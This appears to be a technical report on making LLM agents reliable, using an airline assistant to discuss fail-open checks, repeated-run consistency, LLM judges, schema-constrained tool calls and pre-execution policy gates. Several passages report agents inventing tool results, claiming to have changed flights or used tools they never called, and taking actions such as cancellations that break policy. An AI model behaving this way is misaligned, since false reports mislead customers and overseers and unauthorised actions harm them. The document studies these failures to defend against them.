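OpenAI's hallucination check fails open when its judge's output is malformed, while NVIDIA's fails closed when its judge runs out of tokens. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the company's guardrails fail open by default. If a guardrail cannot run, for example because a developer mistyped a model's name, the program continues as if the guardrail had found nothing. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although it keeps the service running without protecting the customer from errors. In the optional "fail-secure" mode, the program raises an error instead. Developers who choose it should still test what happens with malformed output, which OpenAI's documentation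 covers separately.

Suppose 5% of checks fail at random in the first example. If they fail open, recall across all answers drops from 75% to about 71%, and the error rate among delivered answers rises from 3.0% to 3.4%. If they fail closed, the error rate stays at 3.0%, but the share of answers withheld rises from 16.5% to 20.7%.

A complete outage of the check is much worse. If the check fails open, the error rate would return to 10%, and the only sign in the airline's figures might be a fall in the number of flagged answers, which staff could mistake for an improvement. Staff would notice at once if it failed closed, because the service would stop.

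The better choice depends on what the check protects. The airline might let a reply about baggage sizes through unchecked, but it should not let the model cancel a booking that way. Some products let developers make this choice for tool calls. Arcjet's documentation, *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, describes a setting that refuses a call whenever the policy gate cannot evaluate it.

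## Predictability as agreement between repeated runs

A workflow is predictable when repeated runs turn out alike. For example, two couples who hold the same tickets and ask for the same change should pay the same fee, even if the assistant words its replies differently.

A workflow can be predictable without being accurate or useful. An assistant that quotes an outdated €50 fee to every customer is predictable but wrong. One that responds to every request with "Please contact customer service" is just as predictable but doesn't answer any of them. A guardrail can therefore make a workflow more predictable by blocking more of its answers.

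Determinism is a stricter property that requires identical input to always produce identical output. A deterministic assistant may still charge two customers different fees because they phrased the same request differently.

An assistant can be well calibrated without being predictable. If it succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell whether its next run will succeed.

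### Counting unbroken runs of success

Both the assistant that always quotes €50 and the one that always refuses score zero on pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed. For a task with c successes in n runs, the usual estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all successes. If the assistant changes a flight correctly in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate for four runs is 70/210, or 33%. Researchers then average over tasks.

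If the true success rate were 80% and the runs were independent, the chance of four successes in a row would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. The estimate from ten runs is lower because it allows for the chance that 8 out of 10 was lucky.

When tasks vary in difficulty, repeated runs are not independent, because the assistant tends to fail repeatedly on the hard ones. In the extreme case, the assistant always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so pass^4 is 80% instead of the 41% expected from independent runs. Runs can also fail together because of a shared cause, such as an outage.

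*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested the assumption that repeated runs are independent and found it systematically false. It also cites an older result for GPT-4o, which completed 61% of retail tasks on one run but only 25% on all eight runs. If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have completed about 2% on all eight.

Agents still often fail to repeat a success. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only 36% every time, so its outcome varied on about 42% of them. Toloka, a vendor, tested 18 models on routine enterprise tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a pass^5 (success on all five runs) of 52%.

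### Measuring agreement in more detail

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability. It calls agreement between runs "consistency" and uses "predictability" only for well-judged confidence. Two measures cover rule-breaking and its severity, and the other ten fall into the groups below.

| What it measures | Calculation |
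|---|---|
| Agreement of outcomes | The average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Agreement of steps, by type | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in their mix of actions |
| Agreement of steps, by order | 1 minus the average share of actions to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into another |
| Agreement of resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average relative spread in cost, time and number of calls |
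| Robustness (three measures) | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
| Confidence (three measures) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |

In the team's example, an airline assistant approves the same refund in three of five runs. If approval is correct, p is 0.6 and the outcome score is only 0.04. An assistant might also look up the booking, then the policy, and then change the flight in one run, but look up the policy before the booking in the next. It would score 1 for types of step but 0.33 for their order, because two of the three positions differ.

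An assistant that fails every time gets the maximum outcome score of 1, even if it fails in five different ways. An assistant that refuses everything also scores 1.

### What the measurements found

Rabanser's team tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. According to the team's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, they scored every task with mixed outcomes as zero in an early version of the paper, so its outcome figures were too low. The corrected airline results below come from the dashboard pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

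| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Agreement of outcomes | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Agreement of steps, by type | 0.760 | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Agreement of steps, by order | 0.613 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Confidence matches success | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures (AUROC) | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a weak model from 2024, had nearly the same outcome score as GPT-5.2 because it failed so consistently. The paper describes five runs per task, but the accuracies and outcome scores in the table exactly fit three runs of 26 tasks. If there were three runs, outcomes varied on seven tasks for Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5, and Haiku failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks in all three runs.

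By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 12 or 13 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. That is true of agreement between outcomes, where the two GPT models differ by one task, but an airline's customers would care more about the five to seven additional tasks that GPT-5.5 completed every time.

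Progress on open-ended work was weaker. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

Later work found that a model's reported confidence can be badly wrong even when the model nearly always succeeds. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five OpenAI models five times each on CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. No model's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. Confidence varied with the number of error messages an agent had encountered, which was unrelated to success.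 If an airline's assistant behaved this way, a rule that sent every low-confidence case to staff would mostly send them correct work.

Agreement between runs may be a better warning sign. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) scored agents at 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving them the same arguments. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time when their tool sequences were stable and 61.2% when they were not. Differences in arguments were not significantly linked to success, although that can't hold for an argument such as a flight date.

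On hard tasks, a model can behave consistently across runs and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs and identified 61 pairings of a model and a hard task in which the model behaved consistently. The benchmark marked 52 of these as wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in an unexpected form, so the model was consistently wrong in about 36.

### Where the variation comes from

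A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A different token early in a run can lead to a different tool call and then a different outcome. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but some reasoning models don't let developers set the temperature.

*Numerical computation.* The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the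 output can depend on how busy the server is.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, with random sampling, the effect was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Server software can prevent batch effects by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some serving frameworks have begun to adopt this method. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that such fixes have a drawback.

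Removing both sampling and batch effects does not make an agent dependable. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this for three small open models, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Each model still solved more tasks in a single run than in all three, presumably because the simulated computer did not behave identically each time.

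*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reworded requests, added irrelevant details and had users correct themselves partway through. The success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, though the test used only 20 tasks and older models. Newer models can do better, at least on structured tasks. On reworded airline requests, GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy and GPT-5.5 kept all of it.

Vague wording also causes variation, because the model may interpret the request differently on each run. When Gonzalez-Pumariega's team rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, GPT-5 solved 57.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 45.4%.

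Tool results can change between runs, for example when a search returns its results in a new order or a booking system times out. Cosmetic changes to the computer's display cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled tool faults almost perfectly, but their test was mild. It injected a fault into 20% of calls, and the published code then automatically retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. As a result, only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the model.

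### What a guardrail can remove or contain

| Cause | What can remove it | What a guardrail can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature zero, or a stored answer in place of a generated one | Limit what a varying output can do |
| Numerical computation | Changes by the company that runs the model, or a stored answer | Limit what a varying output can do |
| Changed wording | Buttons or forms for common requests | Ask the customer to clarify |
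| Changed tool results | Code that standardises formats and retries after a timeout | Stop the task if required data is missing |

Some variation in tool results should remain. If the last seat on Friday's flight has sold, the assistant should answer differently than it did an hour earlier.

An airline that buys access to a model can't control how the provider's servers batch requests, but it can limit the effects by making sure that no run cancels a booking without the customer's confirmation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability in this way, as assurance that an agent stays within intended limits. By that definition, a workflow can be reliable even if its pass^k is low. A policy gate that blocks a wrong cancellation raises pass^k only if the model then finishes the task correctly.

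### Judges that change their verdicts

A guardrail that uses an LLM judge adds variation of its own, because the judge is subject to the same sampling and numerical effects as the model it checks. (Adding retrieved documents can change a verdict too, a separate problem that *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines.)

Studies differ widely on how often verdicts change between runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge tested on chatbot conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had a judge compare the answers of two evenly matched models, and 21.2% of the individual results changed between otherwise identical runs. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A stable average is enough for ranking models, but not for a guardrail, which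 acts on each verdict separately.

Stronger judges with clearer questions give more consistent verdicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of 774 cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised scoring model called Jev changed its verdict at least once in five passes on about 3% of chemistry answers. All of those answers had average scores within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. An airline whose check behaved like this could send answers in that range to staff and expect the same verdict each time on the rest.

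An unstable judge can make a dependable assistant unpredictable. Suppose the assistant always answers correctly, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of its answers. If each question is asked four times and the judge always flags the same questions, customers get a correct answer all four times on 90% of questions. If the judge flags answers at random, this falls to 0.9⁴, or 66%. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts on each answer would raise it to about 89%, but would require three times as many judge calls.

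Three votes may be too few for a judge whose verdicts vary more between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict from 50 trials with 95% probability. A verdict that matches can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would be perfectly consistent.

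## Schemas and tool lists against malformed and invented tool calls

A check written in ordinary code gives the same result on the same tool call every time, while an LLM judge may change its verdict between runs. Developers commonly check calls against a schema and a tool registry. The schema sets the form of a call, such as which arguments it needs and whether each one is a number, a date or text. The registry lists the functions that exist.

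### Five kinds of tool-call error

The airline's assistant, which can look up, change and cancel bookings, can get its tool calls wrong in five ways.

| Error | Example | Can a schema or registry catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that does not exist | A customer wants a seat fee back, and the model calls a refund function that the airline does not have | Yes |
| The wrong tool | A customer asks to move a flight, and the model cancels it | No |
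| An invented argument value | A customer gives no date, and the model fills in 12 June | Only if the value has the wrong form or is missing from a fixed list |
| A call that was not needed | A customer says thank you, and the model looks up the booking again | No |
| A needed call left out | The model says it has changed the flight but never calls the change function | No, because there is no call to check |

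*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar categories and adds one for calls that conflict because they run at the same time. The team gave language models records of failed tasks and asked which step had caused the failure. On tool-use errors, five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 7.2% for random guessing. The test was deliberately hard, since the team kept only records on which four LLM judges had disagreed. Still, the result suggests that airlines should check a call before it runs and not rely on a model to find the error afterwards.

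### How constrained decoding works

Software can check a finished call against the schema, or it can enforce the schema while the model writes the call, so that the model cannot produce an invalid one. The second method, constrained decoding, has five steps.

1. A developer writes the schema. The airline's might require one of three function names, a booking reference of six characters and a date in a fixed format.
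2. Software compiles the schema into a grammar or a state machine, which determines the tokens that may come next at each point in a valid call. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, compares two popular tools: Outlines builds a state machine and XGrammar a grammar.
3. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero, then scales up the others so that they add up to 1.
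5. The model picks one of the remaining tokens, and the software repeats steps 3 to 5 until the call is complete.

In step 4, an allowed token with probability P gets the new probability

P / Z

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all allowed tokens. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a seat fee, and treat each function name as a single token.

| Function | The model's probability | After step 4 |
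|---|---|---|
| Refund a seat fee (does not exist) | 60% | 0% |
| Cancel a booking | 30% | 75% |
| Change a flight | 8% | 20% |
| Look up a booking | 2% | 5% |

Here Z is 0.4. With the constraint, the most likely result is a cancelled flight instead of a failed call to a nonexistent function. The airline should therefore add "no suitable tool" to the list of permitted names, although the model may not output it.

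Constrained decoding adds little time. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that it slowed two small models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema. An airline whose functions rarely change would need to compile its schema only occasionally.

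### Checking names against a registry

A registry check looks up the function name after the model writes a call and before the software passes the call on. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes one in an assistant for investment advisers. If the name is not in the registry, the software runs nothing and returns a structured error with a code for "unknown tool" and a list of the valid names. The model reads the error like any other tool result and can write a new call in the same conversation.

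In the seat-fee example, the model would learn that it can only look up, change or cancel a booking. It might then tell the customer that it cannot issue refunds, or it might call the cancel function anyway. The airline could make the first outcome more likely by adding an instruction to the error message to tell the customer if no function fits.

A call to a missing function would fail even without a registry check, but with the check, the model receives the reason for the failure and the available alternatives. The failed attempt also stays in the airline's logs, whereas constrained decoding prevents it from appearing. If the logs contained hundreds of calls to a missing refund function, the airline would know that customers want something its assistant cannot do.

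The same kind of lookup works for argument values that have a complete list, such as airport codes and booking references. Another passenger's booking reference would pass, so the airline also needs a policy gate. An invented but valid date would also pass unless the software compares it with what the customer wrote.

### Valid calls with wrong contents

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a benchmark that compares a model's tool calls with the expected function and arguments. Verma ran three small open models on it, with and without constrained decoding. Each model received 200 requests that needed a call (40 in each of five runs) and 200 that had no suitable function.

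| Model | Valid calls: without / with schema | Correct calls: without / with schema | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% / 100% | 52.0% / 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 100% | 55.5% / 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% / 100% | 54.5% / 54.5% | 46.0% |

The schema did not improve correctness for the two models that already wrote valid calls. For Qwen3-8B, it made 31 more calls valid, but the number of correct calls rose by only 11. That gain may come from calls that were already right but written in a form that the scoring software rejected.

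Llama and Mistral wrote calls about equally well, but Mistral called a function in more than half of the cases where none was suitable. An airline that compared them only on requests that need a call would miss this difference.

Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, three of which involved function calls. Without constraints, the models followed the schema on 79% to 100% of the tasks, and with either Outlines or XGrammar they followed it on all of them. The constraint fully corrected some errors. Two models had written receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", and when the schema forced them to write numbers, the numbers were correct.

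Another task needed two calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, made only the search call, with and without constraints. The schema required at least one call, so the output was valid. A schema that required two calls would have forced the model to write a second one, but an airline cannot know in advance how many calls each request needs. A constrained Llama model made both calls and received a full score, although the body of its email was only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

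Other tests show the same limits. *Brief Is Better* (2026) describes a method that forces the model to use the most probable of the real function names. This eliminated invented names but not wrong choices among real functions. In examples from *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), a schema corrected "PerPage" to "perPage" and removed an invented function, but other calls still had wrong values even though they fitted the schema.

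*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) tested constraints on LLM-written code that calls online services. The constraints eliminated invented web addresses, request methods and arguments. On a synthetic test set, average correctness rose, but only to 28% when the model wrote the whole call and 57% when it filled in just the arguments. On real-world code, 6 of 23 models became less accurate at writing whole calls, so the study's advice to always use constraints seems too strong.

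Larger models also produce valid outputs with wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text, scanned pages and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference, and only 46.9% of its outputs were right in every value. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American". The 46.9% figure is the most relevant to tool calls, because one wrong argument can make a call change the wrong flight booking.

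### When a constraint makes answers worse

Enforcing a schema can coincide with a large loss of accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B write 200 calendar bookings from requests in plain English. When Ray only requested the format in the prompt, every booking was valid and 91.5% were correct. When Ray enforced the format with constrained decoding, every booking was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 wrong bookings, 102 were wrong only in their duration. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo and the model booked 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

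Removing tokens probably did not cause this loss. If a model always picks the most probable token, and the call it writes freely contains no forbidden tokens, constrained decoding should produce the same call. Something else probably differed between the two conditions, such as the prompt, the software that ran the model, or an order of fields that the decoder enforced and the validity check ignored. A developer who turns on a provider's constrained mode may change several of these at once, so Ray's advice to test both modes is sensible whatever the cause.

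Ray's main test covered three models with under 2 billion parameters. Each answered 1,000 problems in five output formats, for a total of 15,000 outputs.

| | Format requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, even if malformed | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

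The share of usable right answers hardly changed, because many of the right answers in the first column were malformed. A bigger change was in the malformed outputs, most of which became valid but wrong answers. Software can detect a malformed output and have the model try again, but checking a valid answer against a schema can't show that it is wrong.

Ray recommends letting the model work out the answer freely and enforcing the format only at the end. In a smaller test with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct and usable with this method, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. In the calendar test, late formatting kept the full 91.5%, but only because it reformatted bookings the model had already written.

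Studies conflict on whether enforcing an output format lowers accuracy on reasoning problems. Verma found that enforcing JSON, a standard data format, instead of only asking for it lowered accuracy on 200 school maths problems by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models on maths and letter puzzles and found that constrained decoding matched or beat free writing when the prompt and the expected format were the same. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats.

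Nguyen's team also proves that enforcing a schema cannot lower the probability of the right answer if that answer fits the schema and the model's prior reasoning is the same with or without enforcement. At each step, the software divides the right token's probability by Z, which is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall. The proof does not cover schemas that leave the model no room to reason, and such schemas might explain some of the losses that other researchers found.

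The proof also assumes that the schema permits the right answer. If a tool list has no option for "none", the probability of correctly declining is zero. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) reports that including that option helps only partly. Lee gave three Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) a list of ten tools and the option "None". The test used 200 requests that needed one of the tools and 200 that needed none, each in English and Korean.

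Restricting the output to the eleven options improved the choice of tool in every case. But compared with free writing, it made the models worse at declining in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and better in none. For the smallest model in English, with answers limited to one line, the restriction raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but cut correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%, so an airline using this model would get more correct calls and more unnecessary ones.

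A schema can also stop a model from calling tools at all. Lee cites a study in which this happened to open models because the schema blocked the bracket that begins a call.

The airline might reduce unnecessary tool calls by giving the model fewer tools. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites research showing that unneeded tools make models worse at questions they could answer alone, and that a model is more likely to call a tool whose structure resembles the request. The airline could, for instance, leave out the cancel function until a customer mentions cancelling.

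### Schemas that are too large

Constrained decoding guarantees valid output only if the provider accepts the schema and the model finishes writing. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extracted data from 35 PDF documents using five schemas with 12 to 369 fields. The models produced 107 valid outputs out of 210 (51%) with the schema in the prompt, but only 77 (37%) with each provider's constrained mode.

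Most of the fall came from the schema for CVs, which every provider's constrained mode rejected. The models had produced 26 valid outputs on that schema without constrained mode. On the 369-field schema for financial reports, no model produced a valid output in either mode. Anthropic's interface also caused some failures unrelated to schemas by rejecting PDFs of more than 100 pages.

The constrained mode had a mixed effect on accuracy. GPT-5's share of correct fields in credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, but GPT-5.2's share in research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. The airline is unlikely to reach these limits because a call to change a flight has only a few arguments. A company using a model to fill in long insurance or tax forms might reach them. Providers may have changed their limits since the test.

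### Three defences and reinforcement learning in ToolRLA

Besides the registry check, Liu's assistant for investment advisers had two defences against invented tools. The prompt listed every function and its schema at each step, and about 5% of the examples in the first stage of training showed a model naming a function that did not exist, reading the error and then choosing the right one.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many tasks and a scoring program rewards good attempts. Invented tool calls fell from about 8% at the start of this stage to under 1% at the end. Liu attributes the fall to the three defences together, but the model had already been trained on the examples of recovery by the first measurement, and the prompt list and registry check were probably in use by then too. Reinforcement learning might account for the whole fall, because it was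 new and its scoring program gave no credit for correctness to an attempt that contained an invented function name.

Liu removed parts of the scoring program one at a time but never removed the check. Measuring the check's effect would have required running the model with and without it, both before and after the reinforcement learning. It also matters whether the 8% counts first attempts, because a registry check cannot stop a model from inventing a function the first time. It can only help the model do better on its next attempt.

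Liu also examined 200 of the trained assistant's remaining failures.

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 39% |
| Missing tool call | 26% |
| Incomplete final answer | 21% |
| Invented function name | 9% |
| Doubtful compliance with financial rules | 5% |

A registry of function names can detect only the errors in the fourth row. An airline that buys access to a commercial model could copy the prompt list and the registry check, but it usually couldn't copy the training, so it should not expect the same drop in invented calls.

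### Reasoning models and invented tools

Training can also make invented tools more common. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) chose 296 functions and wrote two requests for each that only that function could fulfil. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. A judge model counted a hallucination if the tested model used or claimed to use a tool it did not have, used the irrelevant tool, or answered the request anyway.

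The team then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks. Only one had to write out its reasoning before each call.

| Version | Hallucinations, no tools | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

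Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucination is most closely associated with reasoning. However, the version with written reasoning also improved much more at using tools, so the two versions differ in how much they learned as well as in whether they reasoned. Training on maths problems alone also raised the hallucination rates, so practice with tools is not the only cause.

In the no-tools test, the worst version invented tool calls 90.2% of the time. Telling it not to use tools it had not been given lowered that rate only to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on tool-use tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

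The increase was much smaller in large models than in the one 7-billion-parameter model that jumped to 90%. Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, hallucinated in 1.0% of cases when it had no tools and 15.5% when it had an irrelevant one, compared with 4.4% and 21.3% for its reasoning version. Each test had 296 requests, so the rise from 1.0% to 4.4% was from 3 responses to 13. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model also did worse than the ordinary versions on both tests.

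*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses this result and two other findings about reasoning models to argue that models need to abstain when they are likely to be wrong.

Tests of newer models are less alarming, though none repeats the training experiment. *HalluWorld* (2026), which involved no tool calls, asked models about a simulated grid world and varied how much they reasoned. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning off and at the high setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum. On questions about cause and effect, Sonnet's rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

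*AgentAbstain* includes a disaster-relief task with the tool for checking supplies removed, although the instructions required the model to use it before submitting a request. One model invented the results without calling any tool. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 said that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. This is a single case, and across the benchmark even the best model often failed to abstain when it should have.

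A registry check would not have caught the invented results, because the model made no call. The same problem appears in Yin and colleagues' test, where Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used a tool to find a restaurant and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville". To catch such errors, software has to compare the model's reply with the log of calls. For example, the airline could hold back any message saying that a flight has changed unless the change function ran and reported success.

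## Policy checks before a tool call runs

A tool call can have a real function name and valid arguments and still break the airline's rules. For example, the assistant may cancel a booking before the customer has agreed, or cancel a ticket that isn't eligible. A policy gate checks for such breaches before the function runs.

### How a policy gate works

The benchmark τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The airline allows cancellation in only four cases: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the customer's reason. If a customer asked to cancel an economy ticket bought last week, a gate would handle the cancel call in four steps.

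1. *Hold the call.* The software intercepts the call before the function runs. Many gates hold only calls that change something and let lookups through.
2. *Collect the facts.* It reads the purchase date, cabin and insurance from the booking record. A well-designed gate does not accept the model's own statements as facts, since the model may have invented them.
3. *Compare.* It checks the call and the facts against the written rules.
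4. *Run or refuse.* If it refuses, it returns the reason to the model as a tool result. The model can then correct the call, ask the customer for something or explain why the airline can't help.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial service that checks every tool request against a company's rules before allowing or denying it. Staff can write the rules in plain language, and the service converts them into Cedar, a language for writing policies. The checks run outside the assistant's code, so a compliance team can change a rule without changing the assistant.

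### Rules in code and LLM verifiers

A gate can apply its rules with ordinary code or with an LLM verifier, which is a model prompted to judge the proposed call. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) lists 43 requirements in the benchmark's airline policy and records what a check would need in order to test each one. The breakdown is as follows.

| What the check needs | Requirements | Example |
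|---|---|---|
| Only the call's arguments | 14 | A booking has at most five passengers |
| Records as well | 10 | The payment method is already in the customer's profile |
| The conversation, sometimes with records | 19 | The customer has said yes to the details of the change |

Code can handle the first two kinds well. The third is harder because customers can agree in many ways. A program that searches for the word "yes" will miss "go ahead" and may accept "yes, but not on Friday". An LLM verifier can read the conversation and judge whether the customer agreed.

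Kang and colleagues tested how much the conversation matters by hiding it from an LLM verifier. The assistant then completed none of 104 runs that required a change to a booking, because the verifier could not tell legitimate changes from forbidden ones. When the verifier could see the conversation, the assistant completed 26% of such runs.

### PolicyGuard on 50 airline tasks

Kang's team built PolicyGuard, an LLM verifier with a checklist. Before any customer arrives, a language model turns the written policy into a list of requirements for each function that changes something. When the assistant proposes a call to one of these functions, the verifier receives the call, the checklist, the full policy and the conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it writes one to three sentences on what is missing, such as an offer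 of insurance that the assistant did not make.

The team ran three models four times on each of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, using the same model as both assistant and verifier in each run. The assistant should refuse the customer's request in 24 of the tasks and make a change in the other 26. For comparison, the team tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a written policy into Python checks. ToolGuard's checks could look up records but did not receive the conversation.

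The last three columns count only tasks that succeeded in all four runs, the standard that pass^4 measures.

| Model and gate | Success on a single run | pass^4 | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Change tasks (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no gate | 64.0% | 46% | 18 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, ToolGuard | 57.5% | 52% | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard | 71.0% | 58% | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no gate | 81.5% | 72% | 23 | 13 |
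| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard | 58.5% | 58% | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, PolicyGuard | 84.5% | 78% | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no gate | 70.0% | 48% | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ToolGuard | 51.0% | 44% | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PolicyGuard | 69.5% | 60% | 24 | 6 |

On 50 tasks, PolicyGuard raised pass^4 by 12 points (six tasks) for two models and by 6 points (three tasks) for the third. Of these 15 additional tasks, 13 were refusals.

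The team's main statistical test pools the three models and counts only the tasks whose result changed. PolicyGuard gained 20 tasks and lost 5 (p = 0.003). On refusal tasks it gained 13 and lost none (p < 0.001), while on change tasks it gained 7 and lost 5, which could easily be chance (p = 0.56). The test can count the same task up to three times, once per model, so it may overstate the evidence if PolicyGuard helps all models on the same tasks.

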